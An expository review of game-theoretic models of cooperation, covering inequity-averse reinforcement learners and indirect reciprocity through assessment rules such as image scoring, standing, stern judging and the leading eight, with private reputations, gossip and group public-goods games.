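Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the formula into a reward for reinforcement learners. Their agents moved around a grid, collecting apples worth 1 each. Because agents ate apples at different moments, comparing rewards at a single step would have been nearly meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades over time:

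sᵢ(t) = γλ · sᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here r is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor, and λ helps control how quickly old rewards fade. The agent learns from its own reward minus the two inequality penalties, which are calculated from the running totals s instead of the earnings π.

Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and never return to an area that agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Ordinary learners cooperated poorly in both.

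- Aversion to being ahead worked best in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had it, two agents cleaned consistently. Clearing waste lets other agents collect more apples, so it directly reduces an agent's penalty for being ahead.
- Aversion to being behind worked best in Harvest, where even one such agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. It didn't help in Cleanup, since a fine makes free riding less attractive without making cleaning more rewarding.

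When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalties, the benefits disappeared. This suggests that the penalties help by giving agents an immediate signal about behaviour that harms the group only later. However, fines in Harvest destroyed a large share of the group's rewards, and agents penalised for earning more than others were easy to exploit unless most of the group had the same penalty.

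The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is far below the human thresholds, but it is on a different scale because it applies to running totals. If one agent earns 0.1 more than another at every step and γλ is 0.9, the difference between their totals grows to 1. A β of 0.05 then has the same effect as 0.5 in the original formula, and an α of 5 has the same effect as 50. With slower fading, both equivalents would be larger. The ratio of α to β, 100 to 1, doesn't depend on the scale. A person with β = 0.6 would need an α of 60 to have the same ratio.

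The fines were also far more effective than those in human experiments, with e = 50 instead of 1 to 4. By the calculation above, an agent in a group of five would need an α of only 0.09 to find it worthwhile to fine a much richer agent without help from the others. The success of a single enforcer in Harvest is therefore weak evidence of what the same weights would achieve at e = 3.

Hughes and colleagues left open whether learning agents could evolve inequity aversion without a programmer building it in. Five years later, the agents in *Social preferences in the public goods game* still had social motives that were programmed in.

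## Indirect reciprocity and the rules for judging reputations

In the last two sections, players responded to others in their own pair or group. Indirect reciprocity works between players who may never meet again, so any reward for helping comes later from someone else. Models of it usually pair players at random for one donation game at a time and give each player a reputation, which in the simplest case is either good or bad.

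Every model of indirect reciprocity needs an action rule, which determines whom a donor helps given the reputations involved, and an assessment rule, which determines what reputation observers then give the donor. The usual action rule is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and theorists call players who follow it discriminators. Whether discriminators can sustain cooperation depends largely on the assessment rule.

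### What observers take into account

Under first-order assessment, observers consider only whether the donor helped. Under second-order assessment, they also consider the recipient's reputation, and under third-order assessment, they consider the donor's previous reputation as well. With two actions and two reputations, there are 4 first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules.

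Most research concentrates on four of them. In the table, 1 means the donor gets a good reputation and 0 a bad one.

| Assessment rule | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four rules differ only in how observers judge behaviour towards bad recipients. Image scoring is first-order, so the recipient makes no difference. Under simple standing, a donor can do anything to a bad recipient and still look good, which makes it the most generous rule in the family that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, analyse. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient looks bad either way. Under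 stern judging, the donor has to refuse. (At least one recent preprint misprints the stern-judging verdicts, so borrowed code is worth checking against this row.)

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, first used a model with more than two reputations. Each of 100 players has a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. A player's strategy is a threshold k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Each generation has 125 interactions between random pairs, so a player takes part in 2.5 on average. Players then leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. When help adds b = 1 to the recipient's payoff and takes c = 0.1 from the helper's, players with k = 0 had replaced everyone else after 166 generations. These players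 help anyone who has helped at least as often as refused, including newcomers.

This outcome did not last once Nowak and Sigmund added mutation. Discriminators displaced defectors, but players who helped almost everybody then spread among the discriminators by random drift. Defectors exploited these players and took over again, and the cycle restarted.

Cooperation also depended on how many players knew each other's scores. When about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100.

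A simpler model gives the exact condition. A player's reputation is good if they helped the last time they were a donor, and bad if they refused. In each round, every player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Discriminators know a given recipient's reputation with probability q, and help when they don't know it. A good reputation therefore makes a difference only when the donor knows it, and is then worth b. If the game goes on indefinitely, a player is a recipient once, on average, between one turn as a donor and the next. Helping costs c and brings back qb, so it pays if

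q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the probability q that a donor knows the recipient's reputation must exceed 1/3. If the game can end, a good reputation has less time to benefit its holder, so the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 2 for the same payoffs when everyone knows every reputation. These conditions keep defectors out of a population of discriminators, but they don't explain how a population of defectors would start to cooperate, because discriminators gain an advantage only once they are common enough to meet each other.

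### The problem with refusing bad recipients

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that discriminators lower their own scores when they refuse to help a low-scoring player. Under image scoring, a donor earns the same good reputation by helping a bad recipient as by helping a good one. A donor who cares only about payoffs therefore does best by helping both if qb is greater than c and neither if qb is smaller than c, so discriminating between them is never the best choice.

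This does no harm while everybody has a good reputation, because discriminators then have nobody to refuse. But suppose that everyone discriminates, that all observers share the same opinions, and that 5 percent of judgements come out wrong. If g is the share of players with a good reputation, the share after the next round of judgements is

0.95 · g + 0.05 · (1 − g)

Repeating this step brings g down to one half, and any other error rate below 50 percent gives the same result at a different speed. One mistaken bad reputation leads a donor to refuse, which gives that donor a bad reputation too, and so on. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, show that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once the model includes errors, whereas a standing strategy can.

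The economist Robert Sugden proposed standing in 1986. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing. Refusing a bad recipient then saves c without harming the donor's reputation, while helping a good recipient still brings back qb. With the same 5 percent error rate, 95 percent of discriminators have a good reputation under both simple standing and stern judging.

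Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, defends image scoring on practical grounds. To judge whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the recipient deserved help, which depends on whom that recipient had refused earlier, and so on back through the history. One missing interaction can make this impossible to determine, whereas a player with an image score of +15 still looks helpful if a few interactions are missing. This reasonably explains why people might rely on simple scores. Missing history matters less for software that stores an up-to-date good or bad label for every player, since the recipient's label already summarizes the history.

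### The leading eight

In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for stable combinations of rules by pairing each of the 256 third-order assessment rules with each of the 16 action rules that base a donor's choice on both players' reputations. Eight of the 4,096 combinations, known as the leading eight, sustained high levels of cooperation despite errors and resisted invasion by players with any other action rule.

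The eight combinations share five verdicts:

- Any donor who helps a good recipient gets a good reputation, whether the donor was good or bad before (two verdicts).
- Any donor who refuses a good recipient gets a bad reputation (two verdicts).
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation.

Each of the other three verdicts can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Under all eight, donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse to help bad ones. Only a bad donor's action towards a bad recipient varies. The numbering and names below follow *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021).

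| Rule | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | helps |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 0 | 1 | 0 | helps |
| L3 (simple standing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuses |
| L5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| L6 (stern judging) | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuses |
| L7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuses |
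| L8 (judging) | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuses |

Bad donors help bad recipients only under L1 and L2, where helping restores the donor's reputation and refusing doesn't. Image scoring and shunning are not among the leading eight because, under both, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient loses their good reputation.

The stability result assumes that everyone in the population uses the same assessment rule and that invaders differ only in whom they help, so it doesn't show that a population would adopt one of these rules, or keep it if some observers judged differently. It also assumes that everyone holds the same opinion of each player. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that agents that plan ahead can sustain all eight combinations if their discount factor γ exceeds c/b.

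The rules that remain stable can still support different amounts of cooperation. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated 100 agents that imitate higher earners and choose between always helping, never helping and discriminating. With b/c = 5, shared opinions and 1 percent errors in both actions and judgements, the average rates of cooperation were:

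| Assessment rule | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

The gap between stern judging and simple standing probably comes from agents that help everybody. Under simple standing, these agents keep a good reputation and give up only slightly more than discriminators do, so they can spread by drift and let defectors invade. Stern judging gives them a bad reputation whenever they help a bad recipient. This ranking holds when observers share the same opinions, but changes when they disagree.

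### Refusing help or paying to punish

Unlike costly punishment, refusing help saves the donor's resources. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) asked when a population would gain by punishing recipients with bad reputations instead of refusing to help them. A donor in their model can help, refuse, or give up an amount f of its own payoff to reduce the recipient's by d. Observers use second-order assessment, and in a share m of cases they all assign the same wrong reputation. Accuracy is q = 1 − 2m, which is 1 if reputations are always right and 0 if they are random.

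Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 576 combinations of 64 assessment rules and 9 action rules. Only two action rules that involve helping good recipients can be stable:

- Helping good recipients and refusing bad ones is stable, under a suitable assessment rule, if q > c/b.
- Helping good recipients and punishing bad ones is stable, under a suitable assessment rule, if q is greater than both c/(b + d) and f/(b + d).

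The second condition can hold when the first doesn't, because a player with a bad reputation loses b in help and also pays the fine d. The second condition requires observers to give a bad reputation to anyone who refuses, even if the recipient was bad. A donor who refuses to avoid the fee therefore becomes a target for punishment, which removes the advantage of second-order free riders.

But fines also fall on players with an undeserved bad reputation. Each meeting with a good recipient creates b − c, and each meeting with a bad one destroys f + d. A population that punishes does better than one in which nobody helps only if

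(1 − m) · (b − c) > m · (f + d)

If b = 2, c = 1, f = 0.5 and d = 2, then e = 4. With these values and 10 percent of reputations wrong, a population that refuses to help bad recipients earns 0.9 per meeting, and one that punishes them earns 0.65. Refusal remains stable until 25 percent of reputations are wrong. Punishment is the best option between 25 and about 29 percent, and beyond that the population does better if nobody helps or punishes. With a fine of 2.5, the range where punishment is best disappears, because a heavier fine reduces payoffs more each time someone is punished by mistake.

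At b/c = 5, refusing help alone works until 40 percent of reputations are wrong. If agents can withhold help from individuals, a modeller therefore has little reason to add fines for efficiency. The argument is weaker for public goods games, where players can't exclude one person from the shared return.

Evidence from people partly supports the theory. Milinski describes an experiment that combined a public goods game with punishment and rounds of indirect reciprocity. Participants punished much less than they did without the reciprocity rounds, as the theory would suggest. However, they aimed the remaining fines at free riders, whom they punished more severely than before. Groups with both options cooperated more efficiently, and participants preferred having both.

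### Rewarding helpers and looking after one's own name

In 2000, Wedekind and Milinski tested whether people favour strangers with a good record. As Milinski recounts, they put Swiss students in eight groups of ten and gave them pseudonyms. Each student was a donor six times and a recipient six times, with random partners, and knew that direct reciprocity was impossible. Donors saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions, then chose whether to pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who received money had a higher average score for past giving than those who didn't.

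Other players could also see what donors did in this experiment, so someone who gave to a helpful recipient may have wanted to reward that person or to look generous to future donors. Two further experiments in Milinski's review suggest that the second motive is strong. In one, groups of six alternated between a public goods game and indirect reciprocity. Contributions stayed at their high starting level until the experimenters announced that only public goods rounds would follow, and then collapsed. In the other, each player in 20 groups of six used two pseudonyms, only one of which carried over to the indirect reciprocity rounds. Players contributed much more under that pseudonym.

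Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated helping out of indirect reciprocity from helping to build a reputation. Eighty students in Zurich played in five sessions of 16, randomly paired in each of 80 rounds. Helping cost 6 points and gave the recipient 15. For half of the game, each student had a public score showing how often they had helped in their last five turns as a donor. For the other half, their score was private, so helping couldn't improve their reputation.

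| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score public | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| Donor's score private | 37% helped | 32% helped |

In all five sessions, donors with private scores were more likely to help recipients with better records, so some people reward helpers even when they have nothing to gain. But a public score doubled the rate of helping, so concern for their own reputation accounted for about half of the help that donors with public scores gave. Participants with private scores still helped each other in 32 percent of cases, when they could neither reward a good record nor improve their own reputation. Generosity may explain much of that help.

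People also managed their scores fairly precisely. The most profitable public score was 4 out of 5, which earned 2.42 points per round after costs, compared with 1.92 for a perfect score. It was also the most common public score, whereas the most common private score was 0.

Engelmann and Fischbacher classified 39 of the 80 participants as reciprocal because they clearly helped more when the recipient's score was higher. They also compared how often each participant helped when their own score was public and when it was private. Forty-three participants helped at least twice as often when their score was public, and 20 of these never helped when it was private. Participants who responded strongly to having a public score but little to the recipient's score earned the most, at 1.23 times the session average. Reciprocal participants who responded little to having a public score earned 0.69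 times the average.

In a model where agents copy high earners, the strategic players would therefore replace the reciprocal ones, and cooperation would collapse because nobody would be left to reward a good score. Nowak and Sigmund found less than 0.1 percent cooperation when all of their simulated players looked only at their own scores. The experiment supports this objection to image scoring, but it doesn't test standing, because participants couldn't see whom a recipient had refused and so couldn't tell justified refusals from selfish ones.

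### Whether people ask who was refused

Milinski and colleagues tested standing directly in 2001. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary participants and a seventh secretly instructed never to help. Refusing the seventh player should lower a donor's score under image scoring but not under standing. The other participants penalised such donors almost as often as image scoring predicts and far more often than standing predicts. Showing the past decisions of a donor's recipients, as well as the donor's own, made no clear difference. Donors who had refused the seventh player also refused other people less often, as though they expected to have to make up for it.

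Later experiments found more use of second-order information. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, review them:

- In 2005, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels found the highest rates of helping when donors could see second-order information. Donors were more likely to help people who had refused a bad recipient than people who had refused a good one. (Milinski reads the same experiment as evidence for image scoring.)
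- In 2009, Ule and colleagues let donors buy second-order information at a small cost. Among those who helped conditionally, people who relied only on first-order information were about twice as common as people who used both.

*Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which participants also had to pay to look up second-order information. Donors tended to help people who had refused to help someone selfish, and to avoid helping people who had refused to help someone helpful. Many participants still used only first-order information.

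Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, let 152 participants choose what to look at, free of charge. For each of a recipient's last five decisions, donors could reveal what the recipient had done and how often the person on the other side had helped in earlier rounds. They could open at most four of these ten items. After seeing an action, they went on to check whom it had affected less than 30 percent of the time. If they had seen only cooperative actions, the second-order information made no difference to whether they helped. If they had seen only refusals, they were more likely to help when those refusals had targeted less helpful people. (A flowchart in the paper shows the opposite direction, but the regression supports this reading, and so does the discussion.)

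These experiments measure whom people help. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked for the judgements themselves. They recruited three separate samples of 200 people in Japan. One sample read about a restaurant worker who asks a colleague to take over a night shift, another about a neighbour who asks for personal advice, and the last about a donation game. Participants rated the donor on a scale from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The medians implied by the published regression are:

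| What the donor did | Night shift | Personal advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Helping a bad recipient earned nearly the same approval as helping a good one, which contradicts both stern judging and shunning. The median rating for refusing a bad recipient was exactly at the midpoint in all three scenarios. The ratings clustered in the middle, so most people seem to have held a neutral opinion or none at all. A mixture of image scorers and followers of simple standing could have produced the same median, but the ratings would then have formed two separate peaks.

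Tateishi and Imada repeated the donation-game version with 604 people in Japan, using a scale from 0 to 100. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one. Donors who helped a good recipient scored about 4 points higher than those who helped a bad one. This is a slight move towards stern judging, but helping a bad recipient still counted as good overall.

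Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would donate to each donor, and the answers don't fit the ratings. People were more willing to donate to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. The answers were hypothetical, so they carry less weight than results from the paid experiments, where justified refusals usually made people more willing to help. But they are a reason not to treat a rating as a prediction of behaviour.

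### An assessment rule for simulated people

There is strong evidence that people approve of helping good recipients and disapprove of refusing them. There is fairly strong evidence that they also approve of helping bad recipients, so stern judging describes the average person poorly, even though it performs best in models with shared reputations. The evidence is less certain for refusing bad recipients. People judge this less harshly than refusing good ones, but less favourably than simple standing requires, and they often don't distinguish between the two refusals in games where they have to keep track of many interactions. The most direct measurements of these judgements come from Japan, so the finding that people judge refusing a bad recipient as neutral particularly needs testing elsewhere.

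A reasonable default is therefore 1, 0, 1 and a neutral verdict. A model with only two reputations has no neutral value, and the way a modeller fills the gap changes the incentives:

- The donor's reputation can stay as it was. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient remains good and a bad donor remains bad, which are exactly the verdicts of L1. Good donors then have a reason to refuse.
- Observers can choose good or bad at random. Refusing a bad recipient saves c but loses half the value of a good reputation, or qb/2. Discriminating pays only if qb is between c and 2c. At b/c = 5 with known reputations, a self-interested donor would still help everybody, as under image scoring.

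Yamamoto and colleagues also note the match with L1, but they leave open whether a neutral rating means that people withhold judgement or don't know. If they withhold judgement, the first version is better.

Assuming that everyone judges reputations by the same rule may also be unrealistic. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) find that several strategies with different moral judgements coexist in every cooperative equilibrium of their model. In their experiment, more than 75 percent of participants played strategies from the predicted set. Since many participants in other studies ignored second-order information, a simulated population could include some image scorers alongside agents that use L1.

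## Mistakes, private opinions and groups in reputation models

Stern judging produced 96 percent cooperation in the simulations by Pires and colleagues, but only because all observers had the same opinion of each player. If observers form their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes, the same rule can eliminate cooperation.

### Three kinds of error

Reputation models use up to three error parameters:

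- **Failed action.** A donor who means to help fails to do so, with probability μₑ. In the usual version, nobody helps by accident.
- **Wrong assessment.** An observer gives the donor the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes, with probability μₐ. Some models instead let the observer misread the action, with probability ε. Under simple standing, misreading how a donor treated a bad recipient does no harm, because the donor looks good either way. A wrong assessment still gives that donor a bad name.
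- **Missed observation.** An observer sees each interaction with probability q and otherwise keeps their old opinion of the donor.

If reputations are public, the program stores one label per player and everybody uses it. A wrong assessment then misleads everyone in the same way, and a missed observation only delays an update. If reputations are private, the program stores a table called an image matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is player i's opinion of player j. Wrong assessments and missed observations then make observers disagree. Failed actions cause less disagreement because everyone watching sees the same refusal.

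### One wrong opinion under stern judging

Suppose four players, A to D, follow stern judging and see every interaction. All of them consider each other good, except that A mistakenly considers B bad. Nobody makes another mistake.

| Round | What happens | A's verdict | Verdict of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C helps B | C is bad, for helping a bad player | C is good |
| 2 | A refuses C | A is good, for refusing a bad player | A is bad, for refusing a good player |
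| 3 | D helps B | D is bad, for helping a bad player | D is good |

A now considers everyone else bad, and they all consider A bad. These opinions can never change. When B, C and D help each other, A sees bad players helping bad players, and when A refuses to help them, they see a bad player refusing good ones.

The error could also have disappeared if B had helped D in round 1, because A would have seen B help a good player and changed their mind. Schmid (2021) proves in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* that a single wrong opinion under stern judging splits the population into two permanent camps with probability 1/N, where N is the number of players, which is 25 percent for four players and 2 percent for 50.

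Even when a population recovers, it recovers slowly. By Schmid's formula, 50 players need an average of about 175 interactions to recover, compared with 49 to 57 under simple standing. If each of 50 observers misreads 5 percent of what they see, together they make an average of 2.5 errors per interaction, or about 440 in the time the population needs to recover from one.

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) confirms an earlier result by Uchida and Sasaki that, under private stern judging, each player looks good to half of the others in the long run, whatever strategy the player uses. A player who never helps therefore has as good a reputation as one who always follows the rule, and saves the cost of helping.

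### Why discriminating stops paying

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, show that the problem is not limited to stern judging. A donor's new reputation depends on what observers think of the recipient, but the donor knows only their own opinion. If opinions are statistically independent, the donor's opinion doesn't help predict anyone else's, so the donor can do no better than to help everybody or nobody. Under these conditions, no rule can make discriminators stable against every alternative.

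Murase and Hilbe describe agreement with two numbers. The first, h, is the share of all opinions that are good. The second, h_G, is the probability that one player considers somebody good, given that another player does. The two numbers are equal when opinions are independent, and h_G is 1 when reputations are public.

High overall agreement may not be enough to sustain discrimination. Under simple standing, if everybody sees every interaction and 2 percent of assessments are wrong, h is about 0.96 and h_G about 0.98. But most players with a bad reputation are considered bad by only some observers. When a donor considers a recipient bad, a given observer agrees only about half of the time. Refusing to help therefore saves c, but about half of the time the donor loses a good reputation worth b, so discriminating is the best choice only if b/c is below about 2. At b/c = 5, players do better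 by helping everybody, and defectors can easily invade a population that does so.

### The leading eight with private opinions

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested all of the leading eight in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Observers saw each interaction with probability 0.9 and misread 5 percent of the actions they saw. To measure how well each rule separates cooperators from defectors, Hilbe and colleagues simulated 90 players, of whom 30 followed the rule, 30 always helped and 30 never helped. They then simulated 50 players who could switch among the same three strategies by imitating higher earners, with rare mutations and b/c = 5. The table gives the results as Schmid reports them.

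| Rule | Followers considered good by other followers | Always-helpers considered good | Never-helpers considered good | Long-run share of followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
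| L7 | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 (judging) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Defectors took over almost completely under L3 to L6. These four rules give a bad donor a good reputation for refusing a bad recipient, so defectors can improve their reputations by refusing each other. Under L8, everyone ends up with a bad reputation and nobody helps. The two strategies split the population evenly because L8's followers behave exactly like defectors.

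Only L1, L2 and L7 sustained any cooperation, and the cooperation rate was usually below 70 percent. L2 resisted the other two strategies best, but its followers approved of each other too rarely to cooperate fully. A strategy that Hilbe and colleagues left out of the main competition could also invade L2 at b/c ratios between 1.5 and 5. It matches L2 except that its users disapprove when a good donor refuses to help a bad recipient.

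L1 most closely matches the judgements people made in the Japanese surveys, but its followers averaged only 30 percent of the population. They did better at mutation rates between 1 and 10 percent, because they could then coexist with players who always help. A modeller who adopts L1 for its realism should therefore check the results with private opinions and more than one mutation rate.

### Gossip and shared institutions

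One way to restore cooperation is to make opinions agree. In the model by Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, players first form opinions from their own observations and then gossip. In each exchange, one randomly chosen player copies another's opinion of a third. The duration of gossip, τ, determines how much disagreement remains:

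1 − h_G = (1 − h) · e^(−τ)

Opinions are independent at τ = 0 and approach full agreement as τ grows. Murase and Hilbe derive the minimum duration τ at which stern judging becomes stable, which is 0.11 with 2 percent wrong assessments and b/c = 5. The first two columns below follow from their equations. The other two convert τ into the approximate number of times each player must replace each opinion between observations.

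| τ | Donors who help | Replacements per opinion, 10 players | Replacements per opinion, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unstable) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 56% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 94% | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 98% | 15 | 150 |

Gossip can therefore make stern judging work, but an amount that only just reaches the threshold produces little more cooperation than coin tosses would. The amount each player needs also grows in proportion to the population, because random copying takes longer to spread one opinion through a larger group. Murase and Hilbe similarly suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits how large a group can cooperate this way.

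These results assume that players copy anyone and report their opinions honestly. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of combining personal experience with other people's opinions. According to the University of Zurich, relying mainly on private information reduced polarization but also limited cooperation. Populations became stable and cooperative only when players gave special weight to their friends, for example by following their recommendations.

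A shared institution can produce agreement without repeated gossip. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), members of the institution observe donors and broadcast a reputation for each player. When judging a donor, they use the recipient's broadcast reputation instead of their own opinion of the recipient, which prevents splits like the one that started with player A. If everyone uses the broadcasts, h_G is 1. Stern judging is then stable against other action rules when b/c exceeds about 1.04, if 2 percent of assessments are wrong.

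Users pay for the institution through a tax. Under private stern judging, players end up earning nothing, so they gain from the institution as long as the tax is less than what they earn from cooperation.

### Scores, forgiveness and second looks

Other repairs leave opinions private but make them less sensitive to single mistakes. Schmid replaces the good and bad labels with whole-number scores. An observer raises or lowers a donor's score after each interaction and considers the donor good if the score reaches a threshold. If scores run from 0 to 4 and the threshold is 2, a donor with a score of 4 can undeservedly lose two points and still count as good, then regain them in later interactions. Under this system, four of the leading eight were more likely to evolve and sustained high cooperation even with considerable noise. The system works only if defectors can't easily raise their scores.

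Random forgiveness is much less effective, although it works well when the same two partners interact repeatedly. Schmid tested two versions with the leading eight. In one, observers sometimes give a donor a good reputation when the rule prescribes a bad one. This lowered cooperation under every rule, because one observer may forgive an action that another condemns. In the other, donors sometimes help recipients they consider bad. This creates less disagreement because everyone can see the help. It improved cooperation slightly in some cases, but the leading eight still failed to evolve.

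Forgiveness does better with a simpler rule that Schmid calls Generous Scoring. Observers ignore the recipient's reputation, approve of anyone who helped last time, and forgive a refusal with a fixed probability. Without errors, that probability is 1 − c/b (80 percent at b/c = 5), the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat. Murase and Hilbe point out that every other strategy earns exactly as much against a population that uses this rule, so none has an advantage over it, but random drift can still replace it.

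In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) let observers base each judgement on several actions. In one successful method, "look twice, forgive once", an observer considers two actions and tolerates one bad one. According to Penn Today, this method creates enough agreement for cooperation without gossip or institutions, even if people judge by different norms.

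A second look helps observers agree, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose observers misread 5 percent of actions and ignore the recipient's reputation. An observer who looks once wrongly condemns a reliable helper 5 percent of the time. One who looks twice and forgives one bad reading condemns the helper only if both readings are wrong, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. Two observers then disagree about the helper in 0.5 percent of cases instead of 9.5 percent. The drawback is that someone who never helps has a 9.75 percent chance of looking good, up from 5 percent. This kind of tolerance works better than random forgiveness because it depends on evidence that different observers largely share.

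### Judging players in a group

Players in a public goods game can't withhold a contribution from one member alone, so Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, let them respond to the reputations of the whole group. Three players meet at random, and each can contribute 1 token, which is multiplied by R. Each player's decision depends on their own reputation and on how many of the other two have good reputations. Observers use the same information to judge the decision. Reputations are public, so this model leaves out the disagreements described above.

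An action rule needs six entries and an assessment rule needs twelve, which gives 2¹⁸ or 262,144 possible pairs. With all error rates at 2 percent, 656 pairs sustained cooperation and resisted every other action rule at R = 2. The number fell to 250 at R = 1.5 and 128 at R = 1.1. Those 128 also produced the most cooperation, with players earning more than 90 percent of the possible gain. They share five verdicts:

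- If both other players are good, contributing earns a good reputation, whatever the player's own reputation was (two verdicts).
- If both other players are good, withholding earns a bad reputation (two verdicts).
- If exactly one of the others is bad, a good player who withholds stays good.

The remaining seven verdicts can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 assessment rules. Each has one stable, cooperative action rule. Under all 128, players contribute when both others are good, and good players withhold when exactly one of the others is bad. Wei and colleagues summarize this as "all good, help; one bad, halt".

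Stopping the whole project because of one bad member serves to deter free riders. When free riders are rare, each one nearly always meets two good players, so deterrence has to work in groups with one bad member. If both good players withhold their contributions, the free rider earns nothing. Groups with two bad members are too rare to affect stability, so the verdicts for them can vary.

The 128 pairs differ in the minimum gain from cooperation at which they are stable. With 2 percent errors, the least robust pairs keep out players who never contribute only if R is above about 1.09, while the threshold for the most robust is about 1.01. At R = 1.02, 24 pairs remained stable.

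Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of four, where 2,048 pairs share the five corresponding verdicts. Much larger groups could be a problem, because a single bad reputation can stop the project. If 96 percent of players are good, the chance that all of a player's co-players are good is 92 percent in a group of three, but only 46 percent in a group of 20.

### Stuck with bad reputations

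In the two-player version, a population that shares its opinions recovers even if nearly everyone starts with a bad reputation. Occasional errors give some players a good reputation, and others can then restore their own by helping them. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 pairs can leave a population stuck with bad reputations. Under these rules, bad players can't improve their reputation in a group where both others are bad. Under the strictest of them, bad players can improve it only by contributing in a group where both others are good. If only 10 percent of players are good, a bad player has a 1 percent chance of being grouped with two of them.

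The tipping point is easy to calculate for a strict rule under which good players keep their reputation in every kind of group, apart from errors. Suppose that 5 percent of deserved good reputations come out bad, and ignore failed contributions and undeserved good reputations. If g is the share of good players, losses and recoveries balance when

0.05 · g = 0.95 · (1 − g) · g²

Apart from g = 0, the solutions are about 0.06 and 0.94. The share of good members settles at about 94 percent if it starts above 6 percent, and otherwise declines until almost everyone is bad and nobody contributes.

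Wei and colleagues found such traps when observers wrongly assigned bad reputations 5 percent of the time and good ones 0.01 percent of the time, a ratio of 500 to 1. In the example they examined more closely, the trap disappeared at ratios of 20 to 1 or lower, because undeserved good reputations let the population escape. A modeller can also avoid the trap by choosing one of the other 116 pairs, or by starting everyone with a good reputation and checking that shocks don't push the population below the tipping point.

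### Where the error rates come from

The main error rates in these models are assumptions. Hilbe and colleagues use 5 percent for misread actions and 10 percent for missed observations, Murase and Hilbe use 2 percent for wrong assessments, and Wei and colleagues use 2 percent for all errors outside the stuck populations. None of them cites measurements of these rates in people.

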